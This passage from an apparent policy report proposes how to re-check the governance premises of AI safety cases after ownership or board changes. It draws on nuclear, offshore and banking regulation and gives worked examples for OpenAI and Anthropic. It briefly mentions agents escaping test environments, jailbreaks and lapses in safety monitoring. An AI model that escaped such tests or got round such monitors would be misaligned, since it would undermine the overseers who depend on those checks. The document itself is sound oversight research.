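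Researchers can still count failures that are more common than catastrophes, such as filters that stop running, slow repairs after a jailbreak and agents that escape a test environment. Inspectors do this in US coal mines, where they visit every underground mine at least four times a year and record violations in a standard way. No comparable record exists for AI developers. The failures that are easiest to count may also be poor indicators of catastrophic risk, as injury rates were at Texas City.

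### Should a governance change create a presumption of harm?

The evidence does not support a presumption of harm, which would treat a safety argument as failed after any governance change until the developer proved otherwise. Hospital conversions and purchases of primary care practices had little measurable effect on patients, and buyouts of listed companies reduced injuries. The presumption would also count against changes that make a developer safer, such as Paul Christiano's appointment to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, and could discourage companies from making them.

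These mixed results are a reason to check a company after its owner changes. Complications rose by about 25% after one type of purchase and injuries fell by 11% to 15% after another, so a reviewer who knows only that a company has a new owner cannot say which to expect. The reviewer could learn more by asking whether the company has cut the staff who run its safeguards, or has taken on payments that a delay would make hard to meet.

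A stronger objection is that the harm could be severe, so the developer should still bear the burden of proof after a takeover, as it does in any safety case. This is right about premises that have lost their support. If a buyer dismisses the team that repairs the filters, nobody should keep assuming that repairs will take less than a month. The buyer might still show that its own engineers are faster, so the premise is unproven rather than false, and the sale does not cast doubt on the rest of the argument.

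A governance change therefore warrants a check, but a reviewer should not presume harm unless the change combines a demanding financial target with cuts to the people who maintain safeguards, as at Texas City. In that case, the reviewer has good reason to expect harm and should, for now, stop relying on the premises those people supported.

A single check soon after the change would not be enough. Injuries began to fall only in the second year after a buyout, and violations in the coal mines kept rising for years after a listing. The Texas City refinery exploded six years after BP merged with Amoco, and a check on the day the merger closed would have shown most of Amoco's staff and procedures still in place.

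## What do regulators in other industries require when an owner or operator changes?

In some industries, a company cannot change owners until a regulator agrees. US nuclear law requires consent before control of a reactor licence passes to a new owner. British financial law requires it before anyone takes a large stake in a bank or insurer. The UK's offshore oil and gas rules instead require a new operator to have an accepted safety case before it runs an installation. Of these, only the offshore rules require anyone to revise a safety argument. Under the nuclear and financial rules, regulators mainly assess the new owner.

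### Consent to the transfer of a nuclear licence

In the US, 10 CFR 50.80 forbids any transfer of a reactor licence, "directly or indirectly, through transfer of control", unless the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) consents in writing, according to eCFR's *Transfer of licenses*. The NRC's *Procedures for Handling License Transfers* (2017), a manual for its staff, describes both forms. In a direct transfer, a new company takes over the plant and becomes the licensee. In an indirect transfer, the licensee stays the same but someone else gains control of it, for example because a new holding company owns it. Mergers also count as transfers, but name changes and simple internal reorganisations do not.

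Under a rule like this, SpaceX would probably have needed consent to buy xAI, even though Elon Musk controlled both companies.

The licensee usually applies to the NRC. A buyer can apply instead if it has the licensee's written consent or a court order. The application must explain the deal and give as much information about the new holder's finances and technical ability as a first application would. The NRC publishes the transfer application, and the public has 20 days to request a hearing and 30 days to comment.

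The NRC's staff then examine several things, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Reactor License Transfers* describes:

- **Money.** Unless the new owner is a regulated utility, the staff compare its sources of revenue with five years of projected operating costs. They also check its insurance and whether it can pay to decommission the plant.
- **Technical ability.** The staff look at management, staffing and training. How closely they look depends on how much of the existing organisation will change, and in an indirect transfer this is rarely an issue.
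- **Foreign control.** The staff check whether a foreign person, company or government would own, control or dominate the licensee.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must approve a license transfer if the new holder is qualified and the transfer is otherwise lawful. When the licensee stays the same but its parent company changes, NRC staff ask only whether the new parent would affect the licensee's qualifications.

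The test of foreign control has no fixed threshold. According to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2016) staff paper, no percentage of foreign ownership is low enough to be presumed safe, although the staff had approved more than 50% only once, in an unusual case. The NRC can sometimes resolve concerns about foreign control by imposing conditions. When AmerGen, half owned by British Energy, bought the Three Mile Island Unit 1 reactor in 1999, the NRC required AmerGen's American half-owner to keep control of safety decisions and US citizens to make them. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is based on a similar idea, that investors can own much of a company without controlling its safety decisions.

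Congress has since relaxed the restriction. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Exceptions From Foreign Ownership, Control, or Domination* (2026), which took effect on July 7, 2026, lifts it for owners from 37 countries, provided the agency finds no threat to national security or public health and safety. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) recounts how, under the old restriction, a project to build more reactors at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland ended after its US partner withdrew and left only a French company.

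The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now allows eight months to finish its safety evaluation of a transfer at an ordinary operating reactor, and 12 months for other types. This period starts once staff confirm that the application is complete enough to review. The old owner stays in control and the deal cannot close until the NRC consents.

### What the nuclear review leaves alone

The review does not normally reopen the case for the reactor's own safety. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *License Transfers & Mergers* states that plant personnel, procedures and policies are typically not part of a transfer. According to the staff manual, a transfer should not affect public safety because the plant stays the same, its managers usually remain, and the licensee must still obey the same regulations.

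That reasoning holds on the day the deal closes but is weaker for the years that follow, as it was at BP's Texas City refinery. The NRC can rely on continuity because its inspectors will still be at the plant if the new owner changes course. A regulator without inspectors would have no later chance to notice such a change.

A new licensee that wants the NRC to continue with the old licensee's pending requests, such as changes to the licence, must also state under oath that it "adopts and endorses" them.

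### Exelon's reactors

On February 25, 2021, Exelon Generation asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to consent to a spin-off. Its parent, Exelon Corporation, wanted to place it under a new company and give that company's shares to Exelon's shareholders. Exelon Generation would keep running its nuclear plants. The deal covered 23 operating reactors and five that were being decommissioned, according to the NRC's *NRC Approves License Transfers for Exelon Nuclear Plants* (2021).

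The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approved the deal on November 16, nearly nine months after the application. Its order, *In the Matter of Exelon Generation Company, LLC* (2021), set several conditions. The companies had to prove that they had enough insurance. At least five business days before closing, they had to give the NRC the names, addresses and citizenship of the new parent's directors and principal officers. If they did not complete the deal within a year, the consent would lapse unless the NRC extended it. Exelon said it had expected the conditions and that they were no obstacle.

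The NRC approved the new parent before it had a final name. The order required information about the parent's directors but set no competence test for them. The NRC had assessed the new structure and its finances more than the people who would lead it.

The order also covered governance conditions in the licences for Calvert Cliffs, Nine Mile Point and Ginna. These conditions referred to the board of an intermediate company, Constellation Energy Nuclear Group. Exelon Generation was reorganising its subsidiaries and needed the NRC's approval to delete them. A regulator that writes a governance premise into a licence will therefore learn of the change before the company removes that premise, even if no reactor changes.

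The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) consented while three requests for a hearing, including one from the State of Illinois, were still pending, but it reserved the power to rescind or modify its approval after a hearing. The amended licences for the new company, by then called Constellation, are dated February 1, 2022 (NRC, *Constellation Energy Generation, LLC*, 2022). Later that month, the NRC rejected a hearing request from a coalition of anti-nuclear groups, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NRC Scraps Enviros' Request for Hearing on Exelon Plant Transfers* (2022). Had the objectors won, the NRC would have had to unwind or restrict the deal, which would have been harder than refusing it in the first place.

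### A revised safety case for an offshore installation

The UK introduced safety cases for offshore installations after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The current rules, the Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015, place the main duties on one company, the duty holder. This is the operator for a production platform and the owner for a mobile drilling rig. Whether an installation has changed hands therefore depends on who runs it, so a platform can get new investors without a change of duty holder.

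When a new company takes over as duty holder, the safety case needs a material revision, even if the equipment is the same. The process has four main steps:

1. The incoming company revises the case to describe its own management system, including how it will audit its work and supervise contractors.
2. The workforce's safety representatives have a right to be consulted on the revision.
3. The company submits the revised case to the regulator, normally at least three months before the change.
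4. The regulator decides whether to accept it. Until then the revision has no effect, and the existing duty holder remains responsible.

Much of the old case can survive this process. A gas compressor is as likely to leak under the new operator as under the old one if the same people maintain it in the same way. But the case also covers who maintains the compressor, who can shut it down and how a warning reaches that person, all of which may change under the new operator. Similarly, after an AI developer is sold, its test results can still hold, but the new owner may not keep its promises.

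After acceptance, the operator must still follow the procedures it described, review the case thoroughly at least every five years, and seek acceptance again before making another material change. If BP had planned to disband a central safety group at an offshore platform, it would probably have had to explain in advance how the platform would operate without it.

A safety case can still fail to reveal an owner's financial problems. Australia has a similar system, and one of its best-known failures was the *Northern Endeavour*, a floating oil production vessel in the Timor Sea. In 2016, Woodside, a large energy company, sold the vessel to the much smaller Northern Oil & Gas Australia, and a contractor, Upstream Production Solutions, became the operator. In July 2019, the Australian regulator, NOPSEMA, prohibited production until the operator dealt with dangerous corrosion. The owner entered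 administration that September, and the federal government eventually took over the vessel.

NOPSEMA could stop unsafe production, but it could not make an owner without revenue pay for repairs. A review of the owner's finances before the sale might have revealed the weakness. Australia's system had concentrated on the operator, but in 2021 the country added a test of the owner by passing a law that requires approval before anyone takes control of a company holding an offshore petroleum title. Control starts at 20% of the company's votes or shares.

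### Approval of a new controller of a bank or insurer

Under Part XII of the UK's Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, anyone who decides to acquire at least 10% of the shares or votes in a British bank or insurer, or in its parent, must first notify the regulator and get approval. A smaller holding requires the same steps if it gives its owner significant influence over management. The buyer needs approval again before reaching 20%, 30% or 50%.

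The Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, makes the decision for banks and insurers after consulting the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which decides for many other financial firms. The Act limits the review to six matters:

- the buyer's reputation
- the reputation, knowledge, skills and experience of anyone who will direct the firm's business as a result of the purchase
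- the buyer's financial soundness
- whether the firm will still be able to meet its regulatory requirements
- whether the regulator will be able to supervise the group that the firm joins
- any reasonable suspicion of money laundering or terrorist financing

The regulator has 60 working days from receiving a complete application to approve the purchase, approve it with conditions, or object. It can pause this period once to ask for more information, generally for up to 20 working days. If it does not act before the deadline, the purchase counts as approved. A buyer who goes ahead without approval commits an offence, and the regulator can suspend the shares' voting rights or ask a court to order their sale.

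Nationwide Building Society agreed to buy Virgin Money, a bank, in March 2024. It needed this approval, among others, and completed the purchase on October 1. The same part of the Act applies to fund managers, and a case involving one better illustrates conditional approval. In 2022, the Canadian software company Dye & Durham wanted to buy Link Group, whose British subsidiary had managed the failed Woodford Equity Income Fund. That September, the FCA said it would approve the change of control only if Dye & Durham committed to cover up to £306 million of any compensation that the subsidiary could not pay. Dye & Durham did not accept the condition, and the takeover collapsed.

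The FCA's condition made the buyer responsible for a problem the seller had left behind. An AI regulator with a similar power could refuse to approve a takeover unless the buyer promised to pay to fix the developer's known security weaknesses.

### How the three designs differ

| | US nuclear licence | UK offshore safety case | UK bank or insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Direct or indirect transfer of control | New duty holder | Crossing 10%, 20%, 30% or 50%, or gaining significant influence |
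| Who must act | Usually the licensee | Incoming duty holder | Buyer |
| Main subject of review | Finances, technical ability, foreign control | Hazards and the new management system | Buyer's fitness and finances |
| Usual time | Eight months | At least three months | 60 working days, plus any pause |
| If the regulator has not decided | The transfer cannot happen | The old duty holder stays responsible | The purchase counts as approved after the deadline |
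| Change it can miss | New directors under the same owner | New owner of the duty holder's parent | New directors under the same owner |

Regulators differ in what happens when they do not decide, and the difference matters most when they are short of staff. An overworked nuclear or offshore regulator delays a deal, which costs the companies money, while an overworked financial regulator could let a bad buyer through by missing its deadline. The deadline protects buyers from indefinite delay, but the firm's customers bear the risk of a slow review.

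A test of the buyer's money and expertise would probably not have prevented the Texas City explosion, because BP was a rich and experienced oil company in 1999 and would presumably have passed. An offshore-style review would have been more likely to catch BP's changes to safety work, although BP might not yet have planned every cut when the merger closed. For the *Northern Endeavour*, however, an account of how the operator would run the vessel did not ensure that its owner had enough money.

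Replacing a company's directors does not by itself trigger any of the three main reviews. Under separate rules for British banks and insurers, the regulator must individually approve certain senior people, including the chief executive, the chair and the chairs of some important board committees. Ordinary non-executive directors need no prior approval, though the firm must check that they are fit for the role.

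If OpenAI had been a British bank in November 2023, the regulator would have had to approve Bret Taylor as chair. The board change would not have needed approval as a change of controller, because no shareholder crossed a control threshold. If Anthropic had been a British bank, the regulator would have assessed its Founder LLC under the rules on changes of controller before the LLC acquired its voting majority.

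### Why the comparison with AI is imperfect

All three regimes depend on permission that the regulator can withhold. A refusal has force because a company cannot lawfully run a US reactor without a licence or a British bank without authorisation, and an offshore operator cannot run a platform without an accepted safety case. Most AI developers hold no licence to train or release models, so regulators have nothing to transfer or withhold. Even California's attorney general, who is entitled to notice of some changes at OpenAI, would have to go to court to stop one.

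A company that needs permission for a deal also has to produce the evidence. Exelon Generation had to satisfy the NRC before its deal could close. If an AI developer can complete a merger without safety approval, an outsider who doubts the new owner must first obtain information that only the company has.

A reactor stays where it is when its owner changes, but a buyer can copy a model's weights to its own data centres in days. A reactor may run for decades under a similar design, so an eight-month review takes up little of its life, whereas an AI developer might replace its model before such a review ended. The NRC can also compare a new operator with established standards for staffing and training, but there is no agreed standard for how many people a developer needs to repair a classifier in time.

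Share thresholds would also miss some ways a company gains power over an AI developer, such as Microsoft's leverage during OpenAI's crisis and its later hiring of most of Inflection's team. The offshore rules come closer to covering these cases because they put the duty on whoever runs the installation. But Inflection still operated its chatbot after its team left, so even under those rules a review would have depended on someone recognising that the loss of staff had materially changed the safety case.

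## What reassessment should a governance change at an AI developer require?

After a governance change, someone should briefly check the seven governance premises, then review more fully any claim that depends on a weakened premise. Tests of the model itself normally don't need to be redone. Safety engineers already have a method for identifying which claims a change affects, and it needs little modification to cover changes to boards and owners.

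### Tracing a change through an argument

Kelly and McDermid, computer scientists at the University of York, describe this method in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*. They drew partly on discussions with safety engineers at Rolls-Royce, who found it hard to recognise when a seemingly minor change mattered and to trace its indirect effects. Many safety cases also had unstated assumptions, so working out what a change affected took "detective work".

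Kelly and McDermid treat a safety case as a network in which an argument connects requirements, evidence and context. Context includes the assumptions behind the argument. Their method has five steps:

1. Recognise that something has happened that could undermine the safety case.
2. Find the requirement, evidence or assumption that it calls into question.
3. Follow the links to every claim that depends on that item.
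4. Choose a repair, such as finding new evidence, narrowing the conditions under which a claim applies, or weakening the requirement.
5. Make the repair, working down from the highest damaged claim to the evidence.

A repair can damage another part of the argument, so engineers may have to repeat the steps. If no repair works, the developer should withdraw the claim.

Kelly and McDermid's example is a computer that shuts down a nuclear reactor and must respond within 5 seconds. Engineers had calculated a worst-case response of 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response they measured in tests was 2.4 seconds. They then found a flaw in the software used for the calculation. The flaw undermined the calculated figure, but the tests still supported the 5-second claim, with 2.6 seconds to spare. The engineers could have accepted a weaker argument or postponed the repair. Kelly and McDermid thought it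 best to redo the calculation with corrected software. If the new answer were 2.9 seconds, the engineers would replace the 2.7-second figure and leave the 5-second claim unchanged.

A doubtful assumption calls more of a safety argument into question than a doubtful test result. A faulty test affects the claims above it, while a faulty assumption also affects every claim below the one it qualifies. Governance premises are usually assumptions, so if a developer's main claim assumes that the present company operates the model, a sale calls the whole argument into question, including the test results. Most of the argument will turn out to be sound. Kelly and McDermid stress that tracing the effects of a change finds only possible damage. An engineer then decides which effects are real, and Kelly and McDermid recommend recording the reasons for ruling any out.

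If a buyer dismissed the engineers who repair the classifiers, that would undermine the conclusion of the eight-premise argument about novices and biological weapons, but not the red team's results. The buyer could repair the argument by restricting the model to verified customers.

Kelly and McDermid also recommend building arguments that stay valid when some things change. If an argument depends on repairs being finished within a month and the current team completes a drill in five days, a somewhat slower team could take over without invalidating it. An argument is also more robust if two bodies can each restrict access to the model, as long as no single buyer can replace both.

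### Monitoring premises between reviews

*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan and colleagues, 2024) proposes a partly automated system for keeping a safety case up to date after a model's release. It borrows safety performance indicators from self-driving cars. Each indicator is a measurement tied to a particular claim, with a limit set in advance, so the developer knows which claim to re-examine when the measurement crosses the limit. The paper's worked example concerns models that could help with cyberattacks.

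Some governance premises would suit this treatment. To check that classifiers run on every route to a model, a developer could compare the number of conversations on each route with the number that the classifiers screened. This comparison might have exposed Anthropic's 11-month lapse with its contractors much sooner, because it would not have relied on the logs that the faulty setting turned off. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* also recommends keeping timestamped logs of release approvals as evidence. After a change of management, a reviewer could use these logs to see whether approvals had become faster or objections rarer.

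Existing lists of reasons to reopen a safety case mostly concern the model. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* suggests reopening a case after model updates, jumps in capability, wider deployment or new information about threats. It also recommends that developers state what would make a case invalid, such as a new model version. A developer could add a governance condition, for example that the case is valid only while a named committee can halt a release.

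*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a broader promise from Google DeepMind to update its framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reason to believe that the framework's adequacy or the company's adherence to it "has been materially undermined". A change of owner could give it such a reason, but someone at the company would have to recognize that. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to review their frameworks yearly and to publish and justify material changes within 30 days, and the EU's code of practice calls for an update when the reasons for accepting a model's risks no longer hold.

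### OpenAI's proposal for safety cases before training

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI said the documentation should ideally amount to a safety case. It called this "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be difficult.

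*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language report by 卜, describes how OpenAI would approve a training run. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the safety case and independently estimates the risk, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors and internal oversight bodies, such as the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), get access to the case. If a new problem might invalidate the case, OpenAI must be ready to pause all affected runs immediately.

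The proposal therefore covers one aspect of governance, who reviews and approves a run. But neither 卜's account nor the blogger Zvi's outline of its headings, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, includes a review after a change of board, owner or corporate form. The pause rule could cover such a change if OpenAI treated it as a problem that might invalidate the case, but 卜's example is a security vulnerability.

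This omission matters because the people with vetoes are all managers, and a new chief executive might be able to replace them all without changing the approval process. Zvi would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, so that one level of management would not hold them all. That would help, although a buyer who replaced the board could weaken the board's veto too.

The guidelines also apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the use of finished models inside or outside the company, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) extended reviews to later stages. A model now needs one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees and another before it reaches customers. These reviews would be a convenient time to check governance premises. But a change of owner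 after a model reaches customers would not lead to a review, because the model has no further stage to pass.

Altman and Brockman have since proposed shared industry standards that would require developers to show that their safeguards were adequate whenever a model was about to pass a set level of capability, according to InfoCom's Greek-language report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They left open how to enforce this. The requirement again depends on the model, so a change in the company would not trigger it.

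### A graded procedure

This proposed procedure combines Kelly and McDermid's method with rules from other industries and recent practice at AI developers. No developer or regulator has adopted it as a whole. First, before any governance change, the developer lists the governance premises of each safety case and names the person responsible for checking them.

That person must act when certain events occur. The less disruptive events require only a screen, which involves checking the seven premises and should take about a week.

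| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| One director, trustee or committee member changes in the ordinary way | Screen |
| The company issues shares without changing who elects the directors | Screen |
| A new chief executive takes over, with the same board and safety staff | Screen |
| Most of a board or safety committee changes within a year | Full review |
| A merger, sale or new legal form changes who controls or operates the model | Full review |
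| Another company hires most of the people who run the safeguards | Full review |
| An amendment changes who can halt releases, choose most directors or alter those powers | Full review |

A screen leads to a full review if the reviewer finds that a premise has weakened or cannot tell whether one has. The full review covers only the affected premises and the claims that rest on them.

| Premise | Question for the screen | Fresh evidence for a full review |
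|---|---|---|
| Safeguards stay in place | Do the filters run on every route, and will the new management keep them? | Counts of screened conversations; a written commitment |
| Someone can halt a release | Does the same body have this power, and would staff obey it? | Current legal documents; a drill |
| The decider is independent | Have the decider's interests changed, or the people who can remove the decider? | Financial interests; voting rights |
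| Warnings reach the decider | Do the same reporting channels still work? | A test report followed from sender to decider |
| Safety rules cannot be quietly weakened | Do changes still need the same approval and notice? | Amendment rules; a log of recent changes |
| Safety work stays funded | Are the budget and key staff still there? | Spending and staffing before and after the change |
| Access to model weights stays restricted | Can only the same people copy the weights? | Access lists; contracts with investors and partners |

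The evidence on funding should cover computing as well as staff. OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). A new owner trying to save money could cut this expense without laying anyone off.

During a full review, the developer should not weaken safeguards, relax its safety rules, close reporting channels or give new groups access to the weights. It can keep offering existing models unless the review suspends a premise of their safety arguments. It should delay new releases whose safety arguments rely on a disputed premise.

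OpenAI has already restricted part of its work in this way. While its largest training run was on hold in August 2026, it continued smaller runs to test its safeguards. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI also stopped models in its research clusters from executing code or using tools that could reach the internet, then assessed individual workloads before letting them resume.

A full review should take about 30 days. No study supports this exact figure, but a much longer review could outlast the model it concerns. If the reviewer cannot confirm a premise by the deadline, the developer should stop relying on it. OpenAI uses a similar default for serious security alerts, where staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

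An outside reviewer should carry out the full review and publish the result. The reviewer should confirm, revise or suspend reliance on each affected claim, give reasons, and explain which premises the governance change did not affect. The developer can withhold trade secrets from the published version, but not the conclusion.

### First worked run: OpenAI's conversion in October 2025

Suppose OpenAI had made the eight-premise argument about novices and biological weapons for a model that customers were already using in October 2025. The company's conversion to a public benefit corporation would have required a full review, because it changed both the company's legal form and where the power to halt a release came from.

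| Premise of the argument | Effect of the conversion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model could help novices without safeguards | None | Stands |
| The classifiers stop almost all novices | None | Stands |
| Classifiers run on every route | None by itself | Confirm with a count |
| OpenAI will maintain and fund them | No guaranteed budget for safety teams | Confirm from budgets and staffing |
| Warnings quickly reach someone who can restrict access | The SSC's chair becomes an observer on the company's board | Confirm with a test report |
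| That person will act despite lost revenue | Profit no longer counts in safety decisions, but shareholders can help remove directors | Revise to rely on the SSC |
| The board approves and announces weaker rules | There are now two boards | Revise to name the right board |
| Only a small group can copy the weights | Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology expand | Suspend until someone reads the contract |

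Two of the eight premises would need no new evidence. Those two took the most technical work to establish, so the review would take far less effort than a new safety case.

The doubt about the weights would be reason enough to suspend the overall conclusion. Someone at OpenAI with access to Microsoft's contract might resolve it in a day, but an outsider could not. In the meantime, OpenAI could narrow its claim to the risk from customers who use the model on OpenAI's own servers. That narrower claim would still support offering the service, but it would not cover every way a novice might obtain the model.

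The premise about acting despite lost revenue is the hardest to repair. The documents give the SSC the power to restrict a model, but they cannot show that executives would obey. The reviewer could ask for records of earlier delays and for written confirmation from the executives who control access. These records and confirmations would be moderate evidence, because OpenAI's management did not resist the delays that Kolter later described.

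To rely on the SSC, the reviewer would also have needed to know the exact terms of its authority, including whether it could stop an internal test. The reviewer would have raised that question about nine months before the Hugging Face attack. Answering it might not have prevented the attack, but it would have given OpenAI a reason to decide in advance who could stop such a test and who had to inform them.

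### Second worked run: an easier vote to remove Anthropic's trust

Suppose that shareholders could override Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust with 85% of the general votes, and that the board proposed lowering this to two-thirds. The founders control 50.1%, so they would need this many more percentage points:

66.7 − 50.1 = 16.6

That is about a third of the votes held by everyone else, compared with about 70% under the 85% rule. The founders' Class A shares might supply 6 to 8 percentage points, leaving them only 9 to 11 points short.

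The amendment would require a full review because it makes it easier to change who chooses most of the directors. The review should begin when the board proposes the amendment, so that shareholders can see the result before they vote.

Most of Anthropic's safety argument would survive. The amendment would not alter the results of capability tests, the classifiers, the security of the weights or the channels through which staff report problems. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would still make ordinary release decisions. Tracing the change leads instead to three claims:

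- Directors chosen by an independent trust supervise the chief executive.
- The trust independently approves a release when Anthropic's decision relies heavily on the danger from competitors' models.
- The trust can request an outside review and approve the reviewer.

All three would still be true on paper after the vote, but trustees might hesitate to use powers that the founders could easily remove. The reviewer should therefore look for evidence of how much power the trustees have in practice, such as how the largest shareholders intend to vote and whether the trustees have refused management anything before. If the trustees agreed to the amendment, the reviewer should also consider their reasons.

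Without good evidence, Anthropic should stop citing the trust as an independent check on its founders. It could narrow the claim to say that the trust provides advice and can request reviews as long as the founders support it. It could also strengthen the claim by requiring a separate majority of outside shareholders to override the trust.

If the amendment instead raised the threshold, the same review could strengthen the argument, but the reviewer would still need to check who held the votes.

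### Too many reviews, or changes that nobody reviews

Companies change directors and issue shares often, so the procedure could produce a lot of paperwork for little benefit. *Safety Case Maintenance*, a review of ways to update safety cases, found that existing methods flag more parts of a case than a change affects. It also found that companies still do this work by hand, which is expensive and leads to mistakes.

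Too many checks can also make people careless. Kelly and McDermid give the example of a warning buzzer in British trains. If it sounds more often than necessary, drivers may learn to cancel it by instinct and carry on. A safety officer who completed a screen every week might also start doing it without thinking. The list of events should therefore stay short, and one screen should cover every model that shares the same governance premises. OpenAI had one conversion and at least two rounds of new directors in the year after October 2025, which would have been a manageable number of events to screen.

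A short list creates the opposite problem, because a company can become less safe without any of these events. In *Board Oversight of AI*, Erpenbach describes how an AI tool can keep its original approval while its role in a company gradually changes, for example when staff start to follow its advice automatically. She recommends regularly confirming that a system still does what the board approved, with the same risks. The same reasoning applies to the organisation behind a safety argument.

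Two reported events at OpenAI are possible examples. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* reprints a New York Times report that two employees warned executives about inadequate monitoring months before the Hugging Face attack. The executives replied that testing had to move quickly so the models could be released on time. OpenAI said it took all security concerns seriously. The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had split up its Preparedness team, but OpenAI told The Next Web that it had not disbanded the team and that its research leaders all reported to the head of safety. Whichever account is right, neither event involved a new owner or legal form, so the list of triggers would not have covered either.

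Scheduled checks would fill part of this gap. A developer could screen the seven premises every six months even if nothing on the list had happened, and sooner if an indicator crossed its limit. Anthropic could include the result in its regular Risk Reports. The checks would also catch slow effects of an earlier takeover, such as cuts that begin a year after the deal.

### Can new managers review themselves?

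New managers have an interest in finding that nothing has got worse. An outside reviewer helps only if those managers cannot choose a sympathetic reviewer or withhold evidence. The developer should therefore appoint the reviewer in advance, under a contract that continues after a change of control.

OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with outside assessors show what such a contract could contain. Apollo Research, one of the four organisations involved, is to place six people at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports, according to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo needs OpenAI's formal attestation before publishing anything it learns from employees and cannot confirm independently, but it can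 tell readers if OpenAI declines to provide one.

This last condition would limit a governance review more than a technical one. An assessor can rerun a test on a model, but may have only employees' word that a manager ignored a warning. A governance reviewer would need board papers, contracts and interviews, and probably a lawyer as well as AI researchers.

The developer still controls what reviewers can see. Zvi argues that OpenAI's arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access", except to a few categories such as the design of its models. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some findings from an earlier pilot. A reviewer who cannot see enough to judge a premise should record it as unconfirmed, so that the developer cannot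 rely on a claim while withholding the evidence for it.

### Secret deals and sudden dismissals

Companies often negotiate mergers in secret, since a leak could move the share price or end the talks. They could still let the appointed reviewer begin under a duty of confidentiality, as they do with bankers and lawyers. The reviewer could check the buyer's plans before the deal closes and publish the result once the deal is public. In a hostile takeover, the buyer might not cooperate, so the review would have to begin at closing, with the interim limits already in force.

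A dismissal is harder to plan for. If directors knew that removing a chief executive would trigger a burdensome review, they might keep one who had misled them about safety. If OpenAI had had to halt releases when its directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, opponents of the dismissal would have had another argument for reversing it.

For this reason, the appointment of a new chief executive should require only a screen at first, and existing services should continue under their current safeguards. Reinstating a chief executive should also require a screen, since it can weaken a board's effective power more than the dismissal did. At OpenAI in November 2023, the screen would soon have become a full review, because almost all of the staff threatened to leave and most of the directors were then replaced. The procedure would still add some burden to a dismissal, but it would be small compared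 with losing the staff, and directors could reduce it by checking beforehand that the interim chief executive would keep the safeguards running.

### Could a review lend cover to a bad change?

A new owner could cite a completed review as proof that a takeover was safe, even if the reviewer only read documents. Erpenbach warns that a clean process is "evidence of diligence, not a substitute for it". This danger is serious because outsiders may pay more attention to whether a review took place than to its limits.

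Drills make this kind of cover harder to obtain, because a fast response to an unannounced drill is harder to fake than a signed promise. The reviewer should publish the results of any drill and state which premises are supported only by documents. If the buyer refuses a drill, the reviewer should continue to treat the premise that someone can halt a release as unconfirmed.

The developer's safety framework should also bar it from citing a suspended argument in release decisions, since otherwise the review would achieve little. The body that approves releases should have to state which governance premises it relied on and when someone last checked them. A new board could repeal these rules, but the repeal would itself require a full review, and outsiders would know that the old assurance no longer applied.
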